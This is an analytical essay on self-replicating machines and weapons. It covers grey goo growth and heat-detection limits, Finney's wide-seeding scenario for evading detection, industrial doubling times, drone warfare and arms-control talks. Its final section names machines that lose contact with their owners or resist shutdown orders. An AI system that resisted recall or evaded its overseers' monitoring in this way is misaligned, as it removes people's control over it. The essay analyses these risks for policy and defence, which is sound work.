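The fastest estimates come from the debate over grey goo. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to start this, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need machines that can survive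 in the wild.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, quotes Drexler's warning and tries to quantify it. He calls the consumption of an ecosystem by replicators *ecophagy*. He considers an accidental start very unlikely, because a machine that could digest every kind of living matter would take long and deliberate work to design. He then asks how quickly such a machine, if somebody did build one, could convert the roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter on Earth. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight and the machines would consist largely of carbon, so Freitas puts their final mass at about 10¹⁵ kilograms.

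Drexler designed, on paper, a molecular arm that would place about a million pieces per second. Freitas estimates that a minimal replicator with two such arms and a simple computer would contain some 70 million atoms, and could therefore build a copy in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes, and only with suitable food. Arms that moved a hundred times faster might cut the time to one second, but they would run much hotter and make more mistakes. A force sensor of the kind Freitas considers would misread 0.2% of the time at room temperature and 16% at about 730 °C.

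Even 100 seconds looks optimistic. Two such arms would need about 35 seconds just to place 70 million atoms one at a time, which leaves about a minute for everything else, including breaking down a leaf or a beetle into pieces the arms can use. Freitas estimates that converting the biosphere at this speed would take 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. This is shorter than the three hours above because he assumes that each new part starts work as soon as it is finished, even if the rest of the machine is not.

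Replicators also have to reach their food. Freitas calculates that replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres a second from a single release site would need about a month to cover the globe, however fast they copy themselves. From ten thousand evenly spaced sites they would need six hours, and from a million sites 40 minutes. Distance is therefore a good protection against a laboratory accident, which has one release site, but a government with aircraft could largely avoid this delay by releasing replicators at many sites.

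Scarce elements could slow replicators more. The molecular machines that engineers had designed on paper by 2000 use eight elements, and sulphur makes up as much as 8% of their weight, compared with only 0.2% of the human body. A replicator that had to wait for enough sulphur might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, or about five days instead of three hours. A designer who knew this would presumably look for a design that used less sulphur.

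Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of replicator releases about 100 megajoules of heat, which is Drexler's estimate for carbon-rich products when the design doesn't prioritize saving energy. Plants dissipate about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought that nearly reversible processes might in theory dissipate only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. The replicators would use living matter as fuel as well as feedstock, because the plants on a square metre of land hold about ten times as much chemical energy as sunlight could deliver there in a working day. Ordinary rock holds almost no chemical energy, so the scenario threatens the living surface and not the whole planet.

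### Why heat forces a choice

The energy ends up as heat, and heat is the limit on which Freitas's conclusions mostly rest. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. With Freitas's values, the Earth at a temperature of T kelvins radiates 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ watts, of which 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts is sunlight that it has absorbed. The replicators can use only the difference. If the last doubling releases E joules, it must take at least

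t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷) seconds.

Without replicators, the Earth in this simple model sits at 8 °C. Four degrees of warming, which Freitas took to be near the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring, leaves room for about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly a thousand times the power that humanity was using in 2000. His results for the last doubling, converted from seconds, are:

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
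| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 °C (4 degrees of warming) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C (19 degrees of warming) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

At a given efficiency, replicators can spread faster only by giving off more heat, which infrared instruments can detect. Spreading slowly enough to avoid this detection would give defenders months to find them in other ways. Replicators also have a minimum speed, because plants grow back. Freitas estimates that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to outpace regrowth.

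In one scenario, the replicators hold Earth's surface at 27 °C. Their total mass doubles every 100 seconds until it reaches 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001% of the biosphere. After that, heat limits their growth, and the last 17 or so doublings take about seven months.

I would not rely heavily on these durations, because Freitas's own figures cast doubt on them. His estimate of 20 months at four degrees of warming covers only the last doubling, while the seven months cover all the doublings that heat slows down. A more serious problem is that the heat seems too large. The table implies 5 × 10²³ joules in the last doubling and about twice that in all, but Freitas also calculates that burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. The replicators could also use sunlight, but that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. If they cannot release more heat than their fuel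 contains, the heat-limited period lasts about four months at four degrees of warming, and about three weeks at 27 °C. Spreading faster would still cause more warming, but the defenders would have much less time.

### Finney's objection

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, posted to a mailing list in May 2000, the programmer Hal Finney welcomed Freitas's numbers but disputed the reassurance that Freitas drew from them. He argued that the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram assumes designers who are not trying to save energy, whereas an attacker who wanted to escape notice would use less. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to three weeks.

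Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of Freitas's paper, replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He argued that more efficient machines would be slower, because nearly reversible processes have to run slowly. He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient. He also pointed out that turning living matter into machines would change the light it reflects and the gases around it, so heat would not be the only sign of replicators.

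Finney's stronger objection does not assume more efficient replicators. In a second message under the same title as Bradbury's (2000), he supposed that an attacker spreads the seeds widely before any of them start copying, perhaps by aircraft, or as dust over many months. Billions or trillions of sites would then grow at the same time, each too small to show up as a hot spot. The replicators would do nothing to limit the temperature until it neared the boiling point of water. Finney estimated that when the world had warmed by four degrees, they would be only six or seven doublings from that point, or 10 to 12 minutes at 100 seconds per doubling.

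Freitas's formula gives almost the same answer. Keeping the Earth's surface four degrees warmer takes about 10¹⁶ watts, and keeping it at 100 °C takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁷, which is about 38 times as much, or a little over five doublings. The replicators would weigh about 10 million tonnes at the lower temperature and 370 million tonnes at the higher. By then the heat would have killed nearly everything, though the replicators would have consumed less than a hundredth of 1% of the biosphere.

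Finney's "matter of minutes" needs correcting, because the formula gives the temperature at which the surface would eventually settle, and reaching that temperature takes time. At 3.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, heating all living matter to boiling point would take more than an hour even if no heat escaped, and warming the whole atmosphere by the same amount would take about two weeks. This lag would also delay the warning. If the replicators doubled every 100 seconds, living matter would not be four degrees warmer until they were already producing heat at about the rate needed to boil it.

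Better instruments would add little warning time when replicators multiply this fast. An instrument that can detect a population k times smaller adds T × log₂(k) of warning, where T is the doubling time. A millionfold improvement therefore adds about 20 doublings, or 33 minutes. There would also be little to detect before replication began. A trillion seeds of one gigadalton each would together weigh about two milligrams, not counting any protective coating, and would need only an hour and a half to reach the four-degree level.

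Bradbury had argued that existing sensors could detect very small hot spots, and that with enough monitoring people would know the day anyone released replicators. Finney replied that enough monitoring could in principle reveal anything, so the claim was too broad to be useful. Even if Bradbury was right, knowing the day would not help much against an attack that took an afternoon. Finney expected that defenders with weapons in stock would need days to weeks to deploy them, which might be fast enough for the seven-month scenario but not for this one.

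The weak point in Finney's scenario is the doubling time, which he took from Freitas. If the replicators needed a day to double, the seeds would take over seven weeks to reach the four-degree level, and an instrument a million times more sensitive would give nearly three weeks' extra notice. So the objection holds if an omnivorous machine can copy itself in minutes, but is much weaker if copying takes days. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but given his own assumptions, Freitas makes too strong a claim when he says that every scenario he examined appears to permit early detection.

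### Detection and defence

Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in hardware, meaning machines that forage and copy themselves without supervision. He also wanted satellites to monitor the Earth's whole surface in infrared, and a long research programme on countermeasures that would eventually include directly sampling soil, sea and air for replicators.

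Sampling matters because replicators might first grow on nonliving matter. Freitas considers machines that feed on methane in the seabed, on rock or on air. Solar-powered machines that feed on rock would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere. Seabed machines would warm the water detectably once their total mass reached about 20,000 tonnes.

Airborne machines would leave much less time to respond. They would take their carbon from carbon dioxide and their power from sunlight, and Freitas calculates that a single one could multiply until its descendants blocked out the sun in about two days. Only three and a half hours would separate 1% dimming, which existing instruments could detect, from complete darkness. Exponential growth would then stop because the machines would shade one another. As a defence, he proposes releasing 88 kilograms of tiny robots from each of a million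 sites, with a net fine enough to filter the machines out of the air. One sweep would take about a day, so the sky would go dark before it was finished unless the defenders detected the growth well before 1% dimming, for example with dust monitors like those in chip factories.

Freitas prefers defenders that cannot replicate, since they cannot become a second runaway population. To stop the enemy population from growing, the defenders' mass must be at least

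(time to find and disable one replicator ÷ time for a replicator to copy itself) × the replicators' mass.

The mass of defenders needed to contain replicators depends heavily on how quickly the defenders can find their targets. If a replicator takes 100 seconds to copy itself and one second to find and disable, one tonne of defenders can contain 100 tonnes of replicators. If the search takes an hour, containing one tonne of replicators requires 36 tonnes of defenders.

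Freitas argues that defenders have three advantages. They can prepare large stocks in advance, they don't have to divide their effort between fighting and copying, and wrecking a complicated machine takes fewer resources than building one. Bradbury also made this last point when he suggested beams of neutrons as a weapon. But Freitas concedes that an attacker could build up numbers quietly, stop copying, and only then attack, in which case only the advantage of preparation would hold fully. A military replicator would probably be used in this way. An army has no reason to convert the biosphere, so it would need far fewer doublings than in the grey goo calculations.

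The paper's most ambitious defence is a standing force of 10²¹ microscopic robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Packed together, they would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres. Finney objected that this system would be among the most sophisticated applications of nanotechnology imaginable, while the paper assumes attackers less efficient than green plants. Bradbury answered that defence would begin with heat and gas monitoring and grow more complex as the threat did. That works only if defenders always keep pace, and Finney was worried about a period when they had not yet caught up.

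### Machines large enough to see

The robots and satellites that worried Farmer and Belin could not copy themselves in minutes, because a large machine has to mine, smelt and shape tonnes of material. The energy supply alone could delay a copy for years. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. A robot with ten square metres of solar panels might average 400 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours a year, so it would need more than four years just to smelt the metal for a one-tonne copy. Melting scrap aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy, so a machine that built copies from wrecks could work much faster until the wrecks ran out.

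Industry as a whole can double faster, because it has power stations and specialised plants. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research group Forethought, estimated that a fully automated industrial base could double in about a year with existing physical technology. The most detailed calculation so far is *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. It draws on American government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and on data about how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. Binder uses these to calculate the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The method, like the scheme for self-copying machines, goes back to von Neumann. If the rate is g per year, the doubling time is 0.69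 / g years.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants run as in a national emergency | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Plants run 168 hours a week | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency running, with some output for consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| 168 hours a week, with some output for consumers | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

These figures assume that AI and robots can do all the work, that a robot body costs $30,000, and that production methods otherwise stay as they are. They allow for poorer ores by doubling the equipment that mining needs, and for delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Delays matter more as growth speeds up. In an economy that doubles every ten months, tying up machinery for two years in a half-built factory means losing more than two doublings of output.

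Mining slows growth little because it makes up only about 1% of output. Power is a tighter limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from the same series, calculates that solar power plants built by current methods take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves, counting everything their suppliers use. That alone would keep the doubling time above a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects an economy without fossil fuels to take closer to two years than one to double. He also expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them.

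Better designs could be much faster. *Part 4* describes thin solar panels built to last one year instead of 25, and finds that a power system based on them could double in ten days to a month, even with generous allowances for transport. This relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. The estimate is also a limit for the power system only. Robots and chips have long supply chains and might well take longer.

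Critics have objected most strongly on the subject of chips. Commenters on *Part 1* argued that chip production is so complex, and its lead times so long, that extra spending might not speed it up enough. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the equipment to hold everything back, but acknowledged that he had not looked into it in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Cheap but essential parts are easy to miss in a table of dollar values, and the last few percent of closure consists of such parts. Binder accepted another commenter's point that four hours of battery storage is too little for a reliable solar supply.

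A more basic criticism, made by someone who cross-posted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), is that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal "very little about its likelihood". Current production is far from such an explosion. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, and that a shortage of precision gears would currently cap humanoid production at around 500,000 a year, about 30 times actual output. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* treats parts as less of a constraint but raises more doubt about use, since even the most successful companies have deployed only a handful of humanoids in controlled trials.

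For a weapon that has to copy itself in the field, a doubling time of a year is probably optimistic with anything like current methods. Binder's economy has a continent's worth of specialised plants in the right proportions and is not under attack. If a population would double in a time T without losses, its machines must last longer than about 1.44 × T on average or their numbers will fall. Machines that double yearly therefore have to survive for more than 17 months on average. Repair would help, but it would take machines away from building copies. An enemy who destroyed half the population every year could stop machines that double yearly from increasing, but the same rate of destruction would cancel only one of the 23 doublings a year of machines that double every 16 days.

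## Why an army might build them, and what it could build instead

An army that loses a tenth of its machines every month has to replace them or stop fighting. The replacements usually come by road, rail or sea from a distant factory, and the enemy attacks them on the way. The simplest military reason to want weapons that build their own replacements is that they would need fewer convoys. But an army will choose replicators only if they do better than anything else it could build with the same money.

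### What replication would offer

A force of 1,000 machines that loses 10% a month needs 100 replacements a month. To build them all itself, it would have to replicate fast enough to double in about seven months if it had no losses. If it could double only once a year, which is already optimistic in the field, it would build about 58 replacements a month and still need 42 from home. That would be a real saving, but convoys would still have to deliver those machines and any parts the force couldn't make.

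This calculation assumes that the machines that fight also build more machines. But many drones in current wars destroy themselves when they hit their target. A force of single-use weapons would need other machines, kept away from the fighting, to produce more, and those machines would resemble a factory.

Replication saves more money where transport is more expensive. In *Fiasco* (1987), the Stanisław Lem novel whose plot Farmer and Belin found believable, an arms race on another planet spreads into space. Jamming cuts military satellites off from their commanders, so the satellites have to fight without orders. They also have to reproduce, because replacements are expensive to launch.

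Replication could greatly reduce the mass an army has to launch. Suppose it wants 1,000 tonnes of machines on the Moon and can send a 100-tonne seed with 96% closure. It has to ship the seed and 4% of the other 900 tonnes, or 136 tonnes, and at one doubling a year it waits a little over three years. Replication suits satellites around Earth less well, because the only material nearby is other satellites and debris. They would have to fetch more from the Moon or an asteroid, which adds a transport problem. Launches have also become much cheaper since Lem wrote the novel, so reducing launch mass saves less money.

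Zweibelson (2023) argues in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, a Marine Corps University Press article, that people are poorly equipped to operate in space and the deep ocean, and that each military will develop AI weapons because it expects its rivals to. These are good reasons to send robots, but they justify self-replicating robots only if delivering more robots is too expensive or too dangerous.

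An army might also hope to outgrow its enemy. The physicist Mark Gubrud discusses this in the essay on unstable confrontations in the Foresight Institute's archive. Nuclear weapons, he argues, led to a stalemate, whereas self-replicating or fully automated production would press each side to begin a full-scale build-up before the other did. If two rivals start from the same size and both double every T, a head start of D leaves the earlier one ahead by a factor of

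2^(D/T)

for as long as the growth lasts. With a doubling time of a year, a six-month head start gives a 41% advantage. With a doubling time of a month, it gives a 64-fold advantage, and the slower side would have good reason to attack before the gap opened.

### Lem's cheap and numerous weapons

Lem (1983) had already imagined the end of large weapons in *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century*, a mock review of a military history from the year 2105. The piece is also known as "The Upside-down Evolution" because its weapons get smaller and simpler over time.

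Two price trends lead armies to replace a few expensive machines with swarms of artificial insects. The first is the rising price of aircraft. A First World War aircraft cost about as much as a good car and a Second World War aircraft about as much as thirty, while a bomber at the end of the century costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If this continued, each superpower could eventually afford only 20 to 25 new planes. The second is the falling price of the processors that control weapons, which become as cheap as corn. The artificial insects don't need to be intelligent, since a wasp manages complicated tasks with very little nervous tissue, and a soldier that valued its own survival less might even fight better.

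The threat of nuclear attack is another reason to build small, scattered machines, which survive a nuclear strike better than tanks do. A strike would also destroy communications, so Lem gives some of his swarms enough autonomy to fight without a command centre.

In Lem's account, people design and build the first of these armies. Later, machines design the soldiers, test them in combat and send them into mass production, and weapons production moves from the arms industry to the battlefield. The individual soldiers don't copy themselves, but the army as a whole would be a replicator if it also made more of the machines that design and build them. Lem doesn't say explicitly whether it does.

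It is satire, and its cheap processors come from an invented bacterium, but the drone war in Ukraine supports its argument about prices. That argument doesn't explain why production should move to the battlefield. Small weapons are also easier to deliver, which removes part of the reason to have them reproduce. A ten-tonne lorry can carry 10,000 one-kilogram drones.

### A weapon that carries its own factory

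Drexler and Chris Phoenix, then research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, made the most serious case against replicating weapons in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004). They were writing about molecular manufacturing, but most of their reasoning applies to larger machines too.

A free-living replicator has to carry, among other things, a metabolism, a device for making parts, a computer holding the full blueprints, and a shell that can deal with the outside world (Phoenix, *Worse Than Gray Goo*, The Kurzweil Library, 2004). None of this helps a weapon fight. A factory needs such equipment only once, and it can work with purified materials and a steady power supply in a protected place. Drexler concludes in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that systems that don't replicate are simpler and more efficient for molecular manufacturing, so nobody has a reason to do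 the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would need.

Armies might also reject self-replicating weapons because they would be hard to control. Commanders want a weapon to attack what they choose and to stop when they tell it to. Phoenix expected arms races in nanotechnology to produce weapons that destroy much faster than grey goo and are "much more controllable, hence easier to justify using". If so, the greater danger would be the mass production of ordinary weapons that cannot copy themselves. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* similarly warns that the technology could let people produce new weapons quickly and cheaply from a very small manufacturing base, but calls it highly uncertain whether anyone could make grey goo at all.

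An army can therefore increase weapons production exponentially without building weapons that replicate. Drexler describes desktop factories with "no more mobility than a desktop printer". If one of these could build another, the factories would be replicators only in a limited sense, because they would need people to supply materials and power. Their output could double repeatedly, but the weapons they made could not copy themselves.

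If 100 replicators in the field double once a year, they need about 14 years to outnumber all the drones made in that time by a conventional factory that produces 10,000 a month, ignoring losses on both sides. If they double every 16 days, they need just under five months. Replicators that double yearly would overtake the factory's output too late for almost any war, even if the factory never expanded.

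An enemy who captures a working replicator also gets its blueprints and the means to build more, whereas capturing an ordinary drone yields only one drone and some idea of how it works. The owner could encrypt the blueprints or add a lock, but the machine must be able to read its own instructions to copy itself, so the enemy may be able to read them too.

These arguments are convincing where factories are secure and supply routes are open, but weaker for a force that the enemy has cut off. Suppose nine-tenths of a replicator's mass is production equipment, so a tonne of replicators contains a tenth as much weaponry as a tonne of ordinary drones. If the enemy stops 90% of deliveries, only a tenth of the ordinary drones arrive, which cancels their advantage. Even then, the besieged force might do better with a large stockpile or a small factory inside its lines. It would need replicators only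 if the siege outlasted the stockpile and the machines could find enough scrap or ore.

In space, too, high transport costs are a reason to put a factory on the Moon, but that factory could still make weapons that don't replicate. The weapons would need their own factories only if they operated so far apart, or under such heavy attack, that no shared factory could supply them. The satellites in *Fiasco* are in roughly that position.

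Sabotage looks like a better use because it is easier to smuggle in one machine than 10,000. Lem imagines a world where nobody can tell whether a crop failure or hurricane is natural or caused by an enemy's tiny machines, which can't be questioned if caught. But replication makes it harder for the saboteur to stay anonymous. Every copy is another specimen for investigators to take apart, and the saboteur can't recall the copies once they have done enough damage.

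The objection is weakest when the purpose is to threaten ruin rather than to win a battle. During the Cold War, the strategist Herman Kahn described a hypothetical "doomsday machine" that would destroy everyone if an enemy attacked its owner. The threat is frightening because the machine is unrestrained. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes the view that grey goo would have almost no military value but might serve for blackmail. A government that had no nuclear weapons, or expected to lose them in a surprise attack, might see some value in such a threat.

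It would still be a poor deterrent. The enemy would have to believe that the machines work, and a convincing demonstration would risk releasing them. They would also endanger their owner. Kahn himself thought a doomsday machine unacceptable because nobody could control it, and no state is known to have built one. The Soviet Union did act on the idea of guaranteed retaliation, by building a system that could help launch its missiles after an attack had killed its leaders.

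Germs already copy themselves, so biological weapons offer some historical evidence. The United States renounced them in 1969, when it had nuclear weapons and doubted that germs were of much military use. This is how Phoenix and Drexler would expect a government to behave. But the Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons, joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Better alternatives make a state less likely to build replicating weapons, but they evidently don't rule it out.

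### Could factory-built drones cause a global catastrophe?

If armies choose factories instead, the result could still be terrible. The most direct attempt to assess this danger is *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* by Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks. Using 2018 prices, he asks what it would take for small autonomous drones to kill everyone, or nearly everyone.

He begins with a deliberately crude model of ten billion people, with one drone for each and no defences. At $30 each, the price of a cheap camera drone at the time, the drones alone would cost $300 billion. He assumes a superpower would spend at most about $100 billion on such a weapon, so the price would have to fall to $10. He thinks mass production could achieve this. By his estimate, making a thousand times as many drones cuts the unit cost about sevenfold, or by roughly 18% each time output doubles.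 At that scale, a drone that had cost under $10 to make would cost about $1.30.

Turchin turns the usual objections to this scenario into conditions for it. In his summary there are four:

- Artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) arrives late compared with narrower AI and advances in manufacturing.
- Drones become extremely cheap, perhaps less than $1 each.
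- Defences against drones lag behind the drones.
- The world's military situation encourages states to build swarms as strategic weapons that can kill civilians.

Elsewhere Turchin adds that the drones would need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, perhaps with the help of larger carrier aircraft. All these conditions would have to hold at once, and someone would then have to order an attack on everybody, or cause one by accident or hacking. He puts the chance of human extinction through drone swarms at about 1%, but gives no calculation or time period, so the figure is best read as "unlikely, but not negligible". He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war that also involves nuclear and biological weapons.

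The paper covers self-replicating drones only briefly. They appear in a long table of possible types, which gives the RepRap printer as the current example of partial self-replication and no example of self-replicating nanorobots. Turchin also lists "partial self-replication of factories" among six developments that could make drones cheaper. The 1% is therefore not an estimate of the danger from replicating weapons. If anything, the paper supports Phoenix and Drexler, because Turchin's route to a possible global catastrophe requires only factories.

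His prices now look too low. A small attack drone in Ukraine costs several hundred dollars, because it has to carry a weapon and fly some distance through jamming. Starting from $500, a sevenfold reduction gives about $70, so ten billion drones would cost about $700 billion. His scenario also requires general-purpose AI to arrive late, which rapid progress since 2018 has made less likely. Both changes make his scenario less plausible, but a swarm far below his threshold for extinction could still kill millions of people.

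### What armies were building in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year, which pilots steer using the picture from the drone's camera. It had bought about 1.5 million in 2024. If the ministry carried out the plan, its purchases tripled in a year, which is a doubling time of about seven and a half months. This is faster than any of the rates Binder calculated for a fully automated economy, and it required no self-replicating machines. Ukraine moved workers and workshops into drone production and imported many of the motors, batteries and electronics, largely from China. A small industry can grow this fast by drawing on other industries around the world, until its suppliers can't keep up. Russia has also been making drones in the millions.

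Some production has moved close to the front. Many Ukrainian brigades run workshops where soldiers assemble, repair and modify drones, and sometimes print plastic parts. Being close matters because each side keeps changing the frequencies it jams, so a drone that worked last month may need a new radio. The American company Firestorm Labs has built a drone factory with 3D printers inside shipping containers, so that a military unit can take it along.

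These workshops shorten the supply line, but their closure is low. They can't make motors or chips, let alone another workshop. They move only the last stage of production to the battlefield. An army that wanted to go further would probably start by making more of the parts locally, and each step would have to save more trouble than it caused.

In current wars, jamming has pushed designers towards autonomy, much as it does in Lem's *Fiasco*. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam, and others use software to complete an attack after they lose the pilot's signal. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives activists' view that armies in a few conflict zones have already used drones that can strike independently, but not widely. Lem also described a pressure towards reproduction, which current wars don't show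 because lorries can still supply the front.

Despite its name, the Pentagon's Replicator programme did not involve self-replication. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023 with the aim of fielding several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. She wanted the department to replicate a faster way of getting new weapons into service. Companies made the drones in factories, and by the deadline the military had reportedly received hundreds rather than thousands. The programme is good evidence that a leading military wants numerous, expendable weapons, but little evidence of whether it would want them to reproduce, since nobody could have offered it a self-replicating weapon.

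### Banning them in advance

Farmer and Belin hoped that treaties would suppress self-reproducing weapons before anyone built them. Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before it was in wide use. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting particular kinds of weapon, agreed to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies gave up little, since they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. If Phoenix and Drexler are right that replicators make poor weapons, armies would probably give up little by banning them too, but if replicators would make good weapons, a ban is more important and much harder to get.

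The earliest detailed rules on self-replicating machines were written for developers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces them from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* through discussions in the 1990s to the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology, which took shape in 1999 and 2000. The guidelines' central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. But the guidelines are voluntary, and a secret military laboratory is among the least likely places to follow them.

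Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann have argued instead for preventive arms control, with governments prohibiting the most dangerous military uses of nanotechnology, including self-replicating weapons, before the technology matured. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* proposes regulating nanotechnology factories, because most of their products, like ordinary cars, could not turn into grey goo. The exception is a product with a general ability to manufacture, which would in effect be an unregulated factory. A treaty based on this principle could allow automated arms factories and forbid any weapon that contained one, but it would not restrict mass-produced drones.

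No government has proposed a treaty specifically on self-replicating weapons, so the closest test of Farmer and Belin's hope is the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed these since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block an agreement. At the December 2021 review conference, a majority wanted to start negotiating binding rules. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this.

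The parties then asked a group of government experts to draw up the elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the experts could discuss its contents without settling whether it would be binding. They finished on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that all 128 parties had agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use, which was more than many people had expected after years of talks.

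The next review conference, in November 2026, had to decide what to do with that text. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, and around 100 countries supported having such rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026). Support seems to have grown a good deal since 2021, when Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries calling for new law. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. bdnews24 (2026) had reported in March that the United States and Russia argued existing law is enough. Because the conference decides by consensus, the added support made little difference. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether the accord would be binding.

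Even a binding agreement on autonomous weapons might not cover replicators. A replicator that waited for an officer's permission to fire would probably fall outside the rules, at least until it began firing without permission.

Human Rights Watch suggested avoiding the consensus rule by negotiating a separate treaty, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. This would let willing states act at once, but the states most likely to build the weapons could stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Any weapon ban could lose members in the same way if governments feel threatened and think they need the weapon.

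Lem was even more pessimistic. In his mock history, arms talks fail because weapons change faster than diplomats can agree, so every agreement is out of date by the time the parties sign it. A government that offers to give up a weapon also makes its rivals suspect that it has a better one. Brazil's ambassador said in November that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. But diplomats have an advantage with replicators that they lacked with drones, because no army has replicators yet and no officers or companies depend on them for their careers or business.

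Verifying a treaty would be difficult even if every government signed it. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. A good replicator would use common materials, and a self-copying mining operation built for peaceful purposes could have almost all the same equipment as a military replicator. Inspectors could track imported chips and bearings while replicators still depended on them, but that method would stop working as replicators came closer to making all their own parts.

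Small violations would also matter more than they do with other weapons because one hidden replicator, unlike a hidden warhead, could become about 1,000 after ten doublings. Annual inspections might be adequate if it doubled yearly but would be nearly useless if it doubled daily. A state could also destroy all its machines and keep the design on a pocket-sized drive. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectorate, and negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001.

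A ban on outdoor trials might be easier to check than a ban on designs. An army would be taking a risk if it used replicators it had never tested outside a laboratory, and trials long enough to show that several generations worked would be harder to hide than a design in a computer file. A ban on trials would help most with large, slow machines, because a whole trial of very small ones might fit inside a sealed building.

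## How control could be lost after deployment

Suppose that no treaty prevents it, and an army sends self-replicating weapons into the field. The argument's fourth premise is that nobody could then recall or dismantle them. There are three quite different ways this could happen:

- *Lost contact*: the owner wants the machines to stop, but the order never reaches them.
- *Deadlock*: the owner could stop the machines today, but dares not while the enemy still has its own.
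- *Resistance*: the order arrives, and the machines ignore it or prevent anyone from enforcing it.

Lost contact, deadlock and resistance can all occur in machines with little or no intelligence. A broken antenna is enough to lose contact, and deadlock can occur without any fault. Even a fairly simple machine could resist by rejecting a genuine order that it mistook for a forgery.

Farmer and Belin first raise the problem of political deadlock, recalling how hard it is to get governments to dismantle nuclear weapons. They add that even if governments agreed, the machines might be "literally out of our control". This could mean losing contact with the machines or the machines resisting, and they don't say which. Both happen in Lem's *Fiasco*, where jamming cuts off satellites that later become hostile to everyone. The cause matters in practice because better radios would help with lost contact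 but not with political deadlock.

The nuclear comparison is evidence only about deadlock, and it is imperfect even there, because rivals can disarm partially and slowly while they watch each other. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, and South Africa dismantled all six of its bombs. Nuclear arsenals also weaken when governments neglect them, because warheads need maintenance. Many contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every 12 years. Replicators that doubled every year could instead become about a million times as numerous over 20 years of neglect, if they had enough materials.

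Gradual cuts would also be riskier with replicators. If both sides reduced their forces to 1% and one then cheated, the cheater would be back to full strength in under seven doublings. Self-reproducing weapons would therefore be harder to give up than nuclear weapons, so Farmer and Belin's comparison understates their case.

### Why an army would weaken its own off switch

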